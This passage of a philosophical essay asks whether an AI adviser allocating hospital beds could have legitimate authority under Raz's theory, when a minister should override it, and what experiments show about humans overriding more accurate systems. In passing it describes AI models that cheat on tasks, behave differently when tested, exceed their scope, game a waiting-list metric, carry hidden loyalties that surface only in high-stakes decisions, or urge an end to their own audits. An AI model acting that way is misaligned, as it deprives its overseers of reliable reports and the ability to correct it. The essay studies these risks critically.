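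The official who adopts the advice is a much better candidate for authority. When a Massachusetts senator used ChatGPT to help draft a bill in 2023, he included a clause that attributed any errors to the bill's human authors and not to the language model. Similarly, the hospital managers must carry out the adviser's allocation because the minister has signed it.

Parliament could go further and pass a law that next winter's beds will go wherever the adviser decides. Legislators do something similar when they tie pensions to a price index, since they intend next year's figure to bind the pensions office even though they don't yet know what it will be. Under such a law the minister would have a duty to adopt the adviser's allocation, but the duty would come from parliament's authority over her.

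So the adviser's recommendations probably bind nobody until a person or institution with authority makes them binding. This assumes that the adviser lacks the kind of intentions needed to issue directives. Philosophers who define an intention by its role in producing behaviour might already attribute intentions to advanced AI systems, and others might do so for later systems. If they are right, the adviser could issue directives, and whether it had authority would depend on the rest of Raz's theory.

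### Whose reasons does the advice serve?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, the legal scholar Hugo Cyr applies Raz's dependence thesis to software that supports government decisions and asks what its developers trained it to optimise. The minister wants hospitals to treat patients well and fairly, but the developers could not train her AI adviser on that goal directly. They may have chosen a measurable substitute, such as the number of patients who wait more than a month.

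Cyr lists several ways such systems can depart from the reasons they should serve, even when everyone involved is honest. Programmers may encode a rule wrongly. The system may rely on a correlation with no causal basis, or its decisions may unintentionally harm one group more than others. It may also lack data about some people, for example because official records cover people who use public programmes but not people with private insurance.

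Suppose the adviser learns from public hospitals' records, and many people in the south use private clinics. It will underestimate illness in the south and recommend sending too many beds north. Cyr warns that errors like this can compound, because officials feel pressure to conform and want to treat similar cases alike. After the south has received few beds for three winters, giving it few again looks consistent to them.

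The developer also has its own aims, but this alone doesn't disqualify the adviser, since Raz allows authorities to consider some things that their subjects have no direct interest in. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the needs of a bureaucracy as an example. Just as a ministry may choose a form that is easy to process, a developer may choose a model that is cheap to run. But a developer that tuned the adviser to favour its own customers would breach the dependence thesis.

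An AI adviser would have a hidden loyalty if its makers, or someone who tampered with it, had built in a tendency to serve someone else's interests and kept this from its users. Ministers have always had to worry about aides who secretly work for someone else. An AI adviser could make the problem larger, because the same system might advise dozens of governments with the same hidden loyalty.

An adviser with a hidden loyalty can still pass Raz's main test, the normal justification thesis. Suppose the adviser's developer also sells scanners, and the adviser secretly allocates extra beds to hospitals that buy them. With the adviser's allocations, the hospitals treat 1,000 more patients each winter than they would under the minister's own plan. Without the loyalty, they would treat 1,050 more. The minister still does better by following the adviser, so the adviser passes the normal justification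 thesis, but it breaches the dependence thesis.

Raz's example of the bribed arbitrator suggests how he might deal with such a loyalty. Just as the losing party could ignore the arbitrator's decision, the minister could ignore any recommendation that the loyalty had distorted, but she would first have to identify it. Each allocation might look defensible on its own, since hospitals that buy scanners also have patients to treat. An audit of many allocations might reveal a pattern, but not if the loyalty affects the advice only rarely, such as in a year when the government signs a large contract for scanners. The adviser's average results would be a poor guide to the quality of its advice that year.

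### Can the minister know that the adviser is better?

The knowledge condition requires that the minister be able to form a reliable belief about the adviser's legitimacy. Raz thinks people should investigate more when they stand to gain more, so the minister should investigate her adviser more thoroughly than she would an app that recommends restaurants.

Placani doubts that people can satisfy this condition, partly because believing a claim differs from accepting it, which means acting on the assumption that it is true. In one example she discusses, a person believes a tall ladder is stable but won't act on that belief until she has checked, because a fall would be so serious. People can also accept what they don't believe, as when scientists work with a theory they doubt. Placani argues that Raz's main test supports only acceptance. If the minister would do better by treating the adviser's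 directives as binding, she has a practical reason to act as if the adviser were legitimate, but no evidence that it is.

Raz could answer that, on his theory, an authority is normally legitimate because people do better under it, so evidence that the minister does better with the adviser is evidence that the adviser is legitimate. Placani's gap exists only if legitimacy requires something more. But Placani notes that Raz admits his conditions are not always sufficient and that other moral considerations may matter. So the minister could know that she does better with the adviser and still be unsure whether it has authority over her.

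Placani also uses work by the philosopher Ulrike Heuer to argue that a false belief can explain or excuse an action but cannot justify it. Suppose the minister investigates the adviser carefully, finds nothing wrong, and follows it for years. A journalist then reveals that it had a hidden loyalty that made its advice worse than her own judgment. She deserves little blame, but she never had a duty to follow the adviser, even though she believed she did.

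She also objects that people may sometimes be unable to weigh the value of acting correctly against the value of deciding for themselves. Raz concedes that it is then "undetermined" whether they are subject to authority. Her last objection is that Raz measures an authority by whether it brings people closer to "right reason" but does not fully explain what that is, and people with different values and traditions will have different ideas of it. If the minister cares most about short waiting lists and the opposition cares most about rural hospitals, they can agree on every figure in the adviser's record and still disagree about whether the record is good.

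This seems to me the most serious of Placani's objections for an AI adviser, but it applies more to some subjects than others. The minister and the opposition will agree on whether a forecast of flu admissions was accurate, even if they disagree about nearly everything else.

### Does the knowledge condition require comparable minds?

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimacy, Raz's included, assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Theorists have not had to defend this assumption because it has always been true. Rost tests it on an imagined superintelligent system that governs a limited field, under a constitution that lets people suspend or dissolve it. He also supposes that the system tries to do the job people gave it, so his objections do not depend on the system having bad aims.

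Rost gives two reasons why people may be unable to follow an AI system's reasoning. They may lack the tools to inspect it, which is an engineering problem, or the reasoning may involve steps that no human mind can follow even with full access. In the second case, theories that require rulers to give citizens reasons they can understand will fail. Raz's theory has an advantage here because it lets people judge an authority by its results, and Rost calls it the most promising route to legitimacy for a governing AI.

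He nevertheless thinks that a large enough gap in ability would undermine this route too. People would have to compare the results with what would have happened otherwise, which becomes very hard when a system intervenes widely and changes so much. A far superior system could also predict how people will measure its performance and influence those measures. It might even be the only one able to tell whether a measure still tracks what people care about, in which case people would need the system's own judgment to check it.

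The minister's adviser is much weaker than the system Rost imagines, but it could cause a similar problem on a small scale. If officials judged it by the length of the waiting list, it might learn that hospitals shorten the list by discharging patients early, and recommend allocations that encourage this. The list would shrink while more patients returned to hospital within a month. Officials would notice only if they thought to count readmissions.

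Rost's argument is less convincing where anyone can recognise success. Chess programs play far better than any human, and a spectator who barely knows the rules can confirm this by counting wins. She doesn't need a mind like the program's or any understanding of its moves. Rost also mentions COMPAS, a tool that some American courts used to predict whether offenders would reoffend. Its developer kept its workings secret, but researchers could check its predictions against who had reoffended, and they found that it did no better than untrained volunteers.

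Rost defines a gap in ability as radical when the people overseeing a system can no longer evaluate it independently. Under that definition, the knowledge condition almost automatically fails when the gap is radical. It is more useful to ask on which subjects such a gap exists, which depends at least as much on the subject as on how capable the system is.

### How much evidence does a record provide?

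The number of past cases matters, because a worse judge can be lucky. Suppose the adviser makes the right call 80 percent of the time and the minister 70 percent, and each case is independent of the others. Over ten cases, the minister would do at least as well as the adviser about two times in five. Over five hundred, she would almost never match it. Flu forecasts for a hundred hospitals supply that many cases in five weeks, although cases from the same winter are not independent and so provide less evidence than five hundred independent cases would. A country may reform its constitution only a few times in a century, which is too few to show who judges better.

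A track record is also direct evidence only about the system that produced it. If the developer replaces the model behind the adviser every spring, the minister may have ten winters of results from ten different models. She can learn something about the developer from the earlier results, much as a patient can learn something about a newly hired surgeon from a hospital's past results, but she should trust the new model less than one that had advised her for all ten years.

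Her own abilities may also change. Cyr lists complacency and loss of skill among the effects of automation. After years of signing recommendations, her officials may no longer be able to make a forecast themselves. The adviser would then pass Raz's comparison more easily, but only because the alternative had become worse. The ministry would also have lost its means of checking the adviser, and with it some control.

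### Forecasting results and misbehaviour in tests

Forecasting tournaments provide some of the best evidence that an AI adviser could meet the knowledge condition. Entrants estimate the probability of future events, and the organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. The organisers choose the questions, and nobody can look up the answers in advance. AI systems now compete in these tournaments, and some have finished ahead of most human entrants. Officials could test whether the adviser predicts admissions better than they do by running the same kind of contest.

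Other evidence should make the minister more cautious. By 2026 evaluators had reported AI models that cheated on tasks, models that recognised when someone was testing them, and agents that exceeded the scope they had been given. A model that cheats may earn a high score without having the ability the score is supposed to measure. If a model can tell tests from ordinary use, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave when the minister relies on it.

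The reports about scope bear on Raz's theory differently. An adviser that changed hospital bookings without permission would be acting outside its powers, so on his account the changes would be void, however good they were. The minister would also have reason to doubt that the adviser respects other limits, including those she cannot easily monitor.

These findings are compatible with the forecasting results, because a system can be an excellent forecaster and still exploit a badly designed score. It has little opportunity to do so when it predicts flu admissions, since it cannot make people catch flu. It has more opportunity when its advice affects the outcome by which officials judge it, as with early discharges. The minister's years of results from ordinary use are better evidence than laboratory tests, as long as somebody other than the adviser collects the figures. But she can learn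 little from them about situations that did not occur in those years.

### Which subjects could the adviser have authority on?

Flu forecasts are the strongest case. The outcome is clear within days, there are many forecasts to check, and people with different values agree on what counts as accurate. The minister can compare the adviser's forecasts with those her own officials wrote before the outcome was known. If the adviser is more accurate, she can therefore know it. However, she would be recognising only theoretical authority, because a forecast doesn't settle what she should do about the numbers.

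Diagnosis comes close to this. A biopsy or the later course of an illness often shows who was right, and doctors see many patients with common diseases. But treatment can hide mistakes. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics on the adviser's word and the patient recovers, the illness may have been a virus that would have passed anyway. Rare diseases also supply few cases, so a hospital could have good grounds to rely on an AI system for pneumonia but little for a condition the hospital sees once a decade.

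The adviser's record on bed allocation can be checked only in part. The minister sees how the winter went under the plan she adopted, but not how it would have gone under the other. She could learn more by following the adviser in some regions and her officials in others, if the regions are similar enough and the experiment does not leave patients worse off. Even then, the comparison would cover only the results that she and her critics agree to count. The adviser might build a reliable record of shortening waiting lists while she and her critics still disagreed about whether shorter lists justify longer journeys for frail patients.

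Advice on constitutional reform fails the knowledge condition almost entirely. A new electoral system may take decades to show its effects, and wars, recessions and migration will also have changed the country by then. There are few comparable cases, and citizens disagree about what a good constitution should achieve. An adviser could still be right about the reform, but nobody would have a reliable way to find out beforehand. A good record on hospital beds would be weak evidence, since skill at one task need not carry over to the other.

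War raises questions of both kinds. An adviser could build a track record of predicting how long convoys take or how quickly an army uses its fuel. Decisions to start or end a war are rare, the enemy reacts to them, and no one sees how the other choice would have turned out. A cabinet could therefore have good grounds to believe the adviser's estimate that the enemy has fuel for thirty days, without comparable grounds to believe its judgment that the war is worth fighting.

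## Is it irrational to override an adviser that is right more often than you?

Suppose the minister has good evidence that her adviser is better than she is at choosing where to open new wards. The adviser recommends opening one in the north, but she has studied the same figures and is sure that it should open in the south. Raz thinks that a person who follows such an adviser except when she feels sure that it is wrong will usually do worse than one who follows it every time.

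### The track-record argument

Raz's objection to double counting still allows the minister to treat the recommendation as evidence, but in *The Morality of Freedom* he argues that this will serve her badly. He imagines someone who knows that, over a range of cases, she makes more mistakes than an authority does. This person still makes up her own mind each time, but where the authority disagrees with her, she adds some weight to its side, which changes her decision in some of those cases.

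A person who sometimes overrides a more reliable authority makes mistakes as often as the authority does when she defers to it, and more often when she doesn't. So if she has no other relevant information, she can match the authority's success rate only by deferring every time.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's theory from action to belief. In *A vallási autoritás modern kori védelme* (2023), a defence of religious authority, she argues that another person has authority over your beliefs if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out yourself. Zagzebski thinks this is compatible with directing your own life, because people who want the truth have reason to use the best way of finding it. But she cautions that if the other person is only slightly more reliable than you, it is hard to be sure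 that they are more reliable at all. She adds that it may be reasonable to suspend judgment if two authorities contradict each other and you cannot tell which is better.

### A thousand choices

Suppose a minister faces 1,000 choices between two options, such as which of two hospitals should get a new ward. Each time, one option is right, and beforehand both are equally likely to be. Her adviser picks the right one in 95 percent of cases, and the minister, judging alone, does so in 80 percent. We assume for now that their mistakes are independent, so the cases the adviser gets wrong are no harder or easier for her than the rest.

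They are both right in 760 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the adviser is right in 190 cases, and only the minister is right in 40. So they disagree in 230 cases, or 23 percent, and the adviser is right in about 83 percent of those. The minister is right four times out of five overall, mostly in cases where the adviser would have made the same choice, but only about one time in six when they disagree.

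If she always follows the adviser, she makes 950 right choices. Suppose instead that she tilts the balance as Raz describes and follows the adviser in half of their disagreements, but is no better than chance at choosing which half. She then makes 875 right choices, losing about two-thirds of a right choice per override on average.

She would do better if she could tell when to override. Let *r* be the probability that she is right on a particular case. She and the adviser disagree when she is right and it is wrong, which has probability *r* × 0.05, or when it is right and she is wrong, which has probability (1 − *r*) × 0.95. So when they disagree, she is more likely to be the one who is right only if *r* is greater than 0.95. She has to be more reliable on this case than the adviser, not just more reliable than she usually is.

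Suppose 100 of the choices concern a region where she ran hospitals for twenty years, and she is right about those 98 percent of the time. If she relies on her own judgment there and follows the adviser everywhere else, she makes 3 more right decisions than if she always followed the adviser. But if she overestimates herself and is right only 80 percent of the time there, as usual, she makes 15 fewer. The possible loss is five times the possible gain, so she should rely on herself only if she is more than five-sixths sure that she is right 98 percent of the time there.

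It would be hard for her to be that sure. A judge who is right 95 percent of the time has about a 12 percent chance of making two or fewer mistakes in a hundred cases, so even an excellent record of that length might be luck. She would also have to choose the cases in advance, since it is easy to remember only the overrides that worked.

As the adviser improves, she has less to gain from overriding it and more to lose. In the table, she relies on her own judgment in 100 chosen cases out of the 1,000. She gains the most if she is right in all 100.

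| Adviser's accuracy | Disagreements in 1,000 choices | Disagreements in which she is right | Most she can gain on 100 chosen cases | Loss if she is right on only 80 of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 230 | 40 | 5 | 15 |
| 99% | 206 | 8 | 1 | 19 |
| 99.9% | about 201 | about 1 | 0.1 | 19.9 |

If the adviser is right 99.9 percent of the time, perfect judgment in the cases where she overrides it would give her one more right decision in every 10,000 choices. If she were right in 98 percent of those cases, which was enough to beat the weaker adviser, she would make about two more wrong decisions in every 1,000 than if she always followed the advice.

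### Does her own judgment still count?

Opponents of pre-emption often hold the total evidence view, on which a person should treat an expert's judgment as strong evidence and weigh it together with her own. One of them, Jennifer Lackey, suggests that someone could be right more often than an expert by deferring except when she is certain that the expert is wrong. In the minister's case, where the adviser is right 95 percent of the time, she would gain by overriding it only if she were right in more than 95 percent of all the cases where she felt certain, including those where the adviser agreed with her. If she were that accurate on some group of cases, a defender of pre-emption could say that the adviser was never an authority for her on those cases.

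Arnon Keren suggests suspending judgment in some disagreements. If the minister did so in all of them, she would hold a view only in the 770 cases where she and the adviser agree. She would be wrong in 10 of those, while the adviser is wrong in 50 of all 1,000. This policy is sensible for a historian, who can leave a question open, but the minister has to decide where to put the ward, and the adviser is right in 190 of the 230 cases where they disagree.

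Other critics think that being right often is not all that matters in forming beliefs. Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), calls pre-emption about belief a "Hobbesian" approach. He prefers a "Socratic" one, in which people continue to use their own reasons and understanding carries weight. Katherine Dormandy argues that someone who bases a belief on both an expert's word and her own good reasons can reach the truth as reliably as someone who discards her reasons, and is better justified.

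Their point is easiest to see when the minister and the adviser agree. Suppose she concludes that the ward should open in the north because the northern hospitals are full, and the adviser also recommends the north. If she let its recommendation replace her reasons, she would still believe the right thing but would have a worse answer for a journalist who asked why. She would also be ignoring useful evidence. If she and the adviser make mistakes independently, the adviser is right nearly 99 percent of the time when she agrees with it, but only 83 percent of the time when she disagrees. If she set her own view aside, she would be 95 percent confident in its advice in both cases.

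This difference can change what she should do. Suppose the adviser forecasts that a reserve ward won't be needed, the minister thinks it will, and closing a ward that is needed is ten times as bad as keeping open one that isn't. If the adviser has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, based on its record alone, she should close the ward, because ten times 5 is less than 95. But if her disagreement raises that chance to 17 percent, she should keep the ward open even though she still thinks the adviser is probably right, because ten times 17 is more than 83.

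Defenders of pre-emption have a good reply to this. Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited version of the view in *Epistemic Authority*. They argue that when a layperson learns what an authority believes, she typically gains a reason to think that the authority has already evaluated her evidence, and done so better than she did. If so, she should no longer rely on that evidence directly. In the minister's case, her disagreement would then be no evidence about whether the adviser was mistaken. The adviser would be right 95 percent of the time whether or not they disagreed, and they would disagree in about 167 cases instead of 230.

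The minister can find out which description fits her by writing down her own choice before she reads each recommendation, and later comparing how often the adviser was right when she agreed with it and when she disagreed. If it was right equally often in both cases, she loses nothing by letting its judgment replace hers. If it was right less often when she disagreed, her judgment contains some information that the adviser's lacks. She should then use that information, although in most cases it will not justify an override.

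### Lange's four grounds for withholding deference

Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies this dispute to AI systems. Lange accepts that some of them are epistemic authorities, roughly, systems much better placed than their users to find the truth about a subject. He also sees why pre-emption is attractive for such systems, since they do not get tired and can improve faster than a human expert. But he thinks the usual objections to pre-emption are even stronger when the authority is an AI.

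One objection is that experts can miss something a layperson knows. Lange worries that people who have seen an AI system succeed many times will assume it has already considered whatever they know. His second objection, which he takes from Lackey, is that pre-emption can trap people in communities with bad authorities. People can often recognise a bad human expert by his contradictions or his breaches of his field's standards, but Lange thinks AI systems show few such signs. This seems too strong as a general claim, because an adviser that attaches a probability to each recommendation does show when it is unsure, though the minister would have to check whether those probabilities matched the results. Lange's third objection is that doctors who give up their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis depend on the system without understanding why it might be right.

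Lange's own proposal is that people should defer to such a system by default, but withhold or revisit their deference on any of four grounds:

1. The question lies outside the domain for which the system has been validated, as when the minister asks an adviser that has only proved itself on flu about maternity wards.
2. There is evidence that the system has a systematic bias or keeps making errors.
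3. A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees with it.
4. The person has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of these applies, she should defer. Lange calls this a total evidence view, but it leaves less room for the minister's judgment than the name suggests. If she has the same figures as the adviser but weighs them differently, none of the four grounds applies, so Lange would have her defer, as Raz would. Raz also allows her to act on a burst pipe that the adviser did not know about. The two accounts differ mainly in how they describe her own reasons. In Raz's account, a legitimate authority's directive replaces those reasons, while in Lange's they still count but seldom change the result.

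The fourth ground is the easiest to abuse. The minister often cannot tell what an opaque system has considered, so she can nearly always find it plausible that the system missed something. If this led her to override the adviser in half of their disagreements, she would be back to 875 right choices. She could guard against this by naming the missing consideration before she overrides. Lange also suggests telling the system about it and asking for an updated assessment, which would often settle the matter.

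The third ground requires a comparably reliable authority, because deferring to a less reliable one can lead to more mistakes. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma 2026) discusses a rule that Kempt and Nagel proposed for doctors, under which a second human doctor resolves any disagreement between the first doctor and an AI system. Suppose the minister adopts this rule and asks an official who is right 80 percent of the time, independently of both her and the adviser. He settles her 230 disagreements with the adviser and gets 184 right, which brings the total to 944 correct decisions. That is 6 fewer than if she had always followed the adviser, because even when the official sides with her, the adviser is slightly more likely to be right.

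If two such officials both sided with her and their mistakes were independent, she would be right about 77 percent of the time. But the mistakes of officials who read the same reports and trained in the same ministry are unlikely to be independent, so she would probably be right less often than that.

### Shared mistakes, hard cases and private information

The minister and the adviser probably share some mistakes, because both rely on the same hospital records. If the minister is wrong in all 50 cases where the adviser is wrong, they disagree in 150 cases and the adviser is right in every one, so she should never override it. Their agreement is also less reassuring, because when they agree they are right only 94 percent of the time.

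At the other extreme, she might be right every time the adviser is wrong. They would then disagree in 250 cases, and the adviser would be right in 200 of them. So however their mistakes overlap, an adviser that is right 95 percent of the time will be right in at least four out of five of its disagreements with someone who is right 80 percent of the time. Even a minister who could correct every mistake the adviser made would make more mistakes by overriding it whenever she disagreed than by always following it.

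The assumption that the adviser is equally reliable on every case matters more. Its 95 percent might consist of 900 ordinary cases in which it is right 99 percent of the time and 100 hard ones in which it is right 59 percent of the time. The hard cases might involve newly opened hospitals, for which it has few records. If the minister is still right 80 percent of the time on these, she should rely on her own judgment there and would make 21 more right decisions. An override is justified when she is more reliable than the adviser on the case in front of her, and its average can be a poor guide to that. Lange's first ground is useful because the average may not apply to a question outside the system's tested domain.

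Information that the adviser lacks can also make the minister the better judge of a particular case. Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while her doctor prefers to monitor her without treatment. The system can compare her with many similar patients, but the doctor has heard about her bad experiences with these drugs, which the data may not include. Clinical guidelines do not settle the question, and Pozzi and colleagues stress that the doctor and the system might both be wrong, or each be partly right.

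If there is time, the best response to private information is usually to pass it on. A minister who learns that a southern hospital is about to lose its surgeons can tell the adviser and ask for a new recommendation. If she cannot, she should try to estimate what the adviser would have recommended had it known. This is difficult because the significance of a fact depends on other facts. Losing the surgeons might seem to count against opening a ward in the south, but if the ward is for flu patients, who rarely need surgery, their departure could free up nurses and count in favour. A person who knows something the adviser does not may still be worse than the adviser at judging what follows from it.

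### Preferring to let the expert decide

On a common view, called Reflection, trusting an expert means adopting its probability as your own when you learn what it is. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue that Reflection fails for modest experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the ones worth deferring to. When you learn that certain opinions are the expert's, you become certain of something the expert was not, so you cannot share all of its probabilities.

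Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather let its probabilities settle the matter than rely on your own. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney. More precisely, you defer to the expert if, in every decision you might face, choosing whichever option its probabilities favour has at least as much expected value, by your own probabilities, as any option you could choose yourself.

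For example, suppose the minister thinks flu is equally likely to peak in the north or the south. She knows that the adviser will be 90 percent confident in the north if flu will peak there, and 80 percent confident in the south if flu will peak there. She should be glad to let the adviser decide where the beds go, because in either case it will be closer to the truth than she is. Suppose instead that the adviser is always 80 percent confident in the wrong region. A popular revision of Reflection would still allow her to count as deferring to it, even though she knows it would always send the beds to the wrong place. The definition in terms of decisions rules this out.

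Dorst and colleagues prove that their definition is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust. It requires that if you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least *t*, your own estimate should be at least *t*. They also prove that you defer in their sense exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

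An adviser can therefore be right more often than the minister without earning this kind of trust. Suppose it is right in 95 percent of its forecasts about the reserve ward but always reports complete certainty. Each needless opening costs £1 million, and each wrong closure now does harm equivalent to £30 million. If the ward is needed in half of 1,000 winters and the adviser's errors are evenly split, acting on its own probabilities would lead it to close the ward wrongly 25 times and keep it open needlessly 25 times, for a total of £775 million. A minister who kept the ward open every winter would waste only £500 million. She would do better not to hand over the decision, even though the adviser is the better forecaster, because its probabilities are too extreme.

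A person can also defer on some subjects and not others. The minister might prefer to let the adviser decide everything that depends on next month's flu admissions but nothing that depends on how the public will react to a closure. Dorst and colleagues call this local deference, and point out that most real deference is local.

Their definition compares letting the expert decide with deciding without the expert. The minister can usually also hear the adviser's view and then decide for herself. If she knows that its 90 percent forecasts come true only 85 percent of the time, she can correct for this and will do better than if she had handed over the decision. A perfect reasoner would never do worse this way than by handing over the decision, but real people may, because they can give their own view too much weight.

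### An adviser with the wrong aims

The power of attorney that Dorst and colleagues describe uses the expert's probabilities but the person's own values. An expert that would pursue its own aims may therefore satisfy their definition and still be a bad choice to make the decision.

A hidden loyalty would give the minister's adviser such aims. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it has one, and that if it does, it will behave normally on routine allocations and act on that loyalty only when a great deal is at stake. Ten thousand good routine allocations are then just as likely from a disloyal adviser as from a loyal one, so they should not change her estimate. She would need other evidence, such as an inspection of how the developer trained the adviser.

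A 1 percent chance of disloyalty is a poor reason to override a routine recommendation, which even a disloyal adviser would probably get right. It matters more for major decisions. Suppose that in one such decision, following a loyal adviser would save 15 more lives, on average, than the minister's own plan. If there is a 1 percent chance that the adviser is disloyal, following the adviser is still better unless a disloyal recommendation would lead to at least about 1,500 more deaths than her plan. Few allocations of hospital beds could do that much harm, but some decisions about epidemics or wars could.

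Sometimes the recommendation itself is evidence of disloyalty. Suppose the adviser recommends that the ministry stop auditing it. If a disloyal adviser would certainly recommend this, and a loyal one would do so only one time in fifty, the chance that it is disloyal rises from 1 percent to about 34 percent. The minister could reasonably refuse, even if she knew much less about auditing than the adviser did. But the size of this increase depends on her guesses about how each kind of adviser would behave, and a clever disloyal adviser might avoid such a suspicious recommendation.

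### Keeping the power to override

Whether the minister should override a particular recommendation is a separate question from whether she should keep the power to do so. If the adviser is right 95 percent of the time, she makes, on average, about two fewer right decisions for every three ordinary overrides. Keeping the power doesn't reduce her accuracy unless she uses it badly. She could rationally insist on keeping it while expecting to use it very rarely.

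Lange argues that there is an epistemic case for human control, apart from any moral or political one. If people should stop deferring when one of his four grounds applies, someone has to notice that it applies and be able to act on it. He also thinks this would help human experts keep their skills, because they would have to stay involved to spot the exceptions. That may be optimistic, since Cyr lists complacency among the effects of automation. An official is more likely to keep his skills if he regularly makes his own forecasts and compares them with the results.

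The value of the power to override the adviser depends on how likely the adviser is to fail and how quickly the minister would notice. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a faulty update will reduce its accuracy to 50 percent for the next 1,000 choices. Without the power to override it, she will get 500 of them right. If she has the power and notices the fault after 100 choices, she can make the remaining 900 herself and get 770 right. That is a gain of 270 right decisions if the update is faulty, or 2.7 on average given the 1 percent chance of a fault. About four needless overrides in every 1,000 choices would cancel out this average gain. If the chance of a fault were 10 percent, it would take about forty.

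These figures are based on the assumptions that all mistakes are equally bad and that the minister can always take back the power to refuse advice. Both assumptions understate the value of that power. A disloyal adviser might do most of its harm in a single decision, and the minister could prevent that harm only if she could still refuse. It is also hard for her to regain the power if the adviser, or whoever controls it, can influence whether she does.

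On the other hand, the power to override has drawbacks that do not appear in the count of right decisions. Her officials need time to read the recommendations and skill to judge them, so the ministry must pay people to make forecasts it will rarely use. Hospital managers who know that she can override the adviser will lobby her to do so, and those who lobby hardest may not have the strongest case. In an emergency, an ambulance service that had to wait for her signature might lose more patients to delay than she could save by catching errors.

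She can reduce some of these drawbacks by limiting how she uses the power. She might commit to overriding only on stated grounds such as Lange's, writing down her reason before she knows the outcome, and asking the adviser again before she overrides it if she has new information. In emergencies she could let its recommendation take effect at once and keep the power to reverse it. But none of this would help much if nobody in the ministry could tell that the adviser had started to fail, because the power to override would then gain her almost nothing and every needless override would still do harm.

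## What happens when people override more accurate systems?

The minister's power to override her adviser helps patients only if she uses it in the right cases. Raz's main test compares following a directive with relying on one's own judgment, but the minister can also hear the advice and follow it selectively. Many experiments measure how well people do alone, how well an AI system does alone, and how well people do when they see its advice and make the final decision. If people with advice do worse than the system alone, they would have done better by always following its advice.

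### Do advised people match their advisers?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors difficult written cases based on real patients. Graders scored their diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps without knowing who had written each answer. One randomly chosen group consulted a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other group first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the system's analysis and could revise. Doctors scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 82 percent when they consulted the system second, and 85 percent when they consulted it first. The system alone scored 87 percent, but the trial was too small to rule out chance as the explanation for its lead over the advised doctors.

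An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested whether access to GPT-4 improved doctors' reasoning. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews these trials, access made no statistically significant difference, although GPT-4 did well on its own. Everett and colleagues suspected that the doctors had not known how to use GPT-4, so they designed a system that compared its analysis with the doctor's and pointed out where the two disagreed.

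The researchers told the system to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced its analysis anyway. A minister who wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask for it before she tells the adviser what she thinks.

A later trial used a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from questions that general doctors had sent to specialists, and specialists rated thousands of possible responses by how much they would help or harm the patient. In April 2026, for a later version of the paper, 101 American doctors each wrote plans for six of these cases, two without AI tools, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with anything they liked.

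The doctors did better with access to AI but still scored lower than leading models working alone. Some never used the AI tools, and those who did averaged only about two messages per case. The transcripts contain many good recommendations that the doctors left out of their plans. Wu and colleagues estimate that if the doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

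This worked because a doctor can usually add an item to a treatment plan without removing another. The minister cannot send the same forty beds both north and south, so she often has to choose between her own judgment and the adviser's.

The pattern extends beyond medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects in standard deviations so that they could compare tasks scored on different scales. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and 0.46 better than people alone when people were better.

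The same three researchers have since built an analysis that updates itself, in which AI agents find papers, read them and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new since the 2024 analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35. This second estimate comes from only 54 experiments with widely varying results, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The agents may also have made mistakes, since the researchers checked only small samples of their work. But both analyses found the same pattern for quite different generations of AI.

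Despite these averages, the combination sometimes does best. The 2024 analysis describes experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design on several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying photographs of birds. The table shows their results next to those of Everett and colleagues, whose percentages are graders' scores, not rates of correct answers.

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
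|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult diagnoses | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 90% | 73% |

The advice was equally accurate on reviews and on birds. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on about 88 percent of the reviews and 95 percent of the birds. So on both tasks, someone who always knew which to believe could have beaten the better of the two by about 15 points. In practice, people who had the advice beat the better of the two by 9 points on birds and fell 4 points short of it on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, the minister would be worst at choosing when to override her adviser on the subjects where its advice is most useful to her.

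### Bail judges who depart from an algorithm

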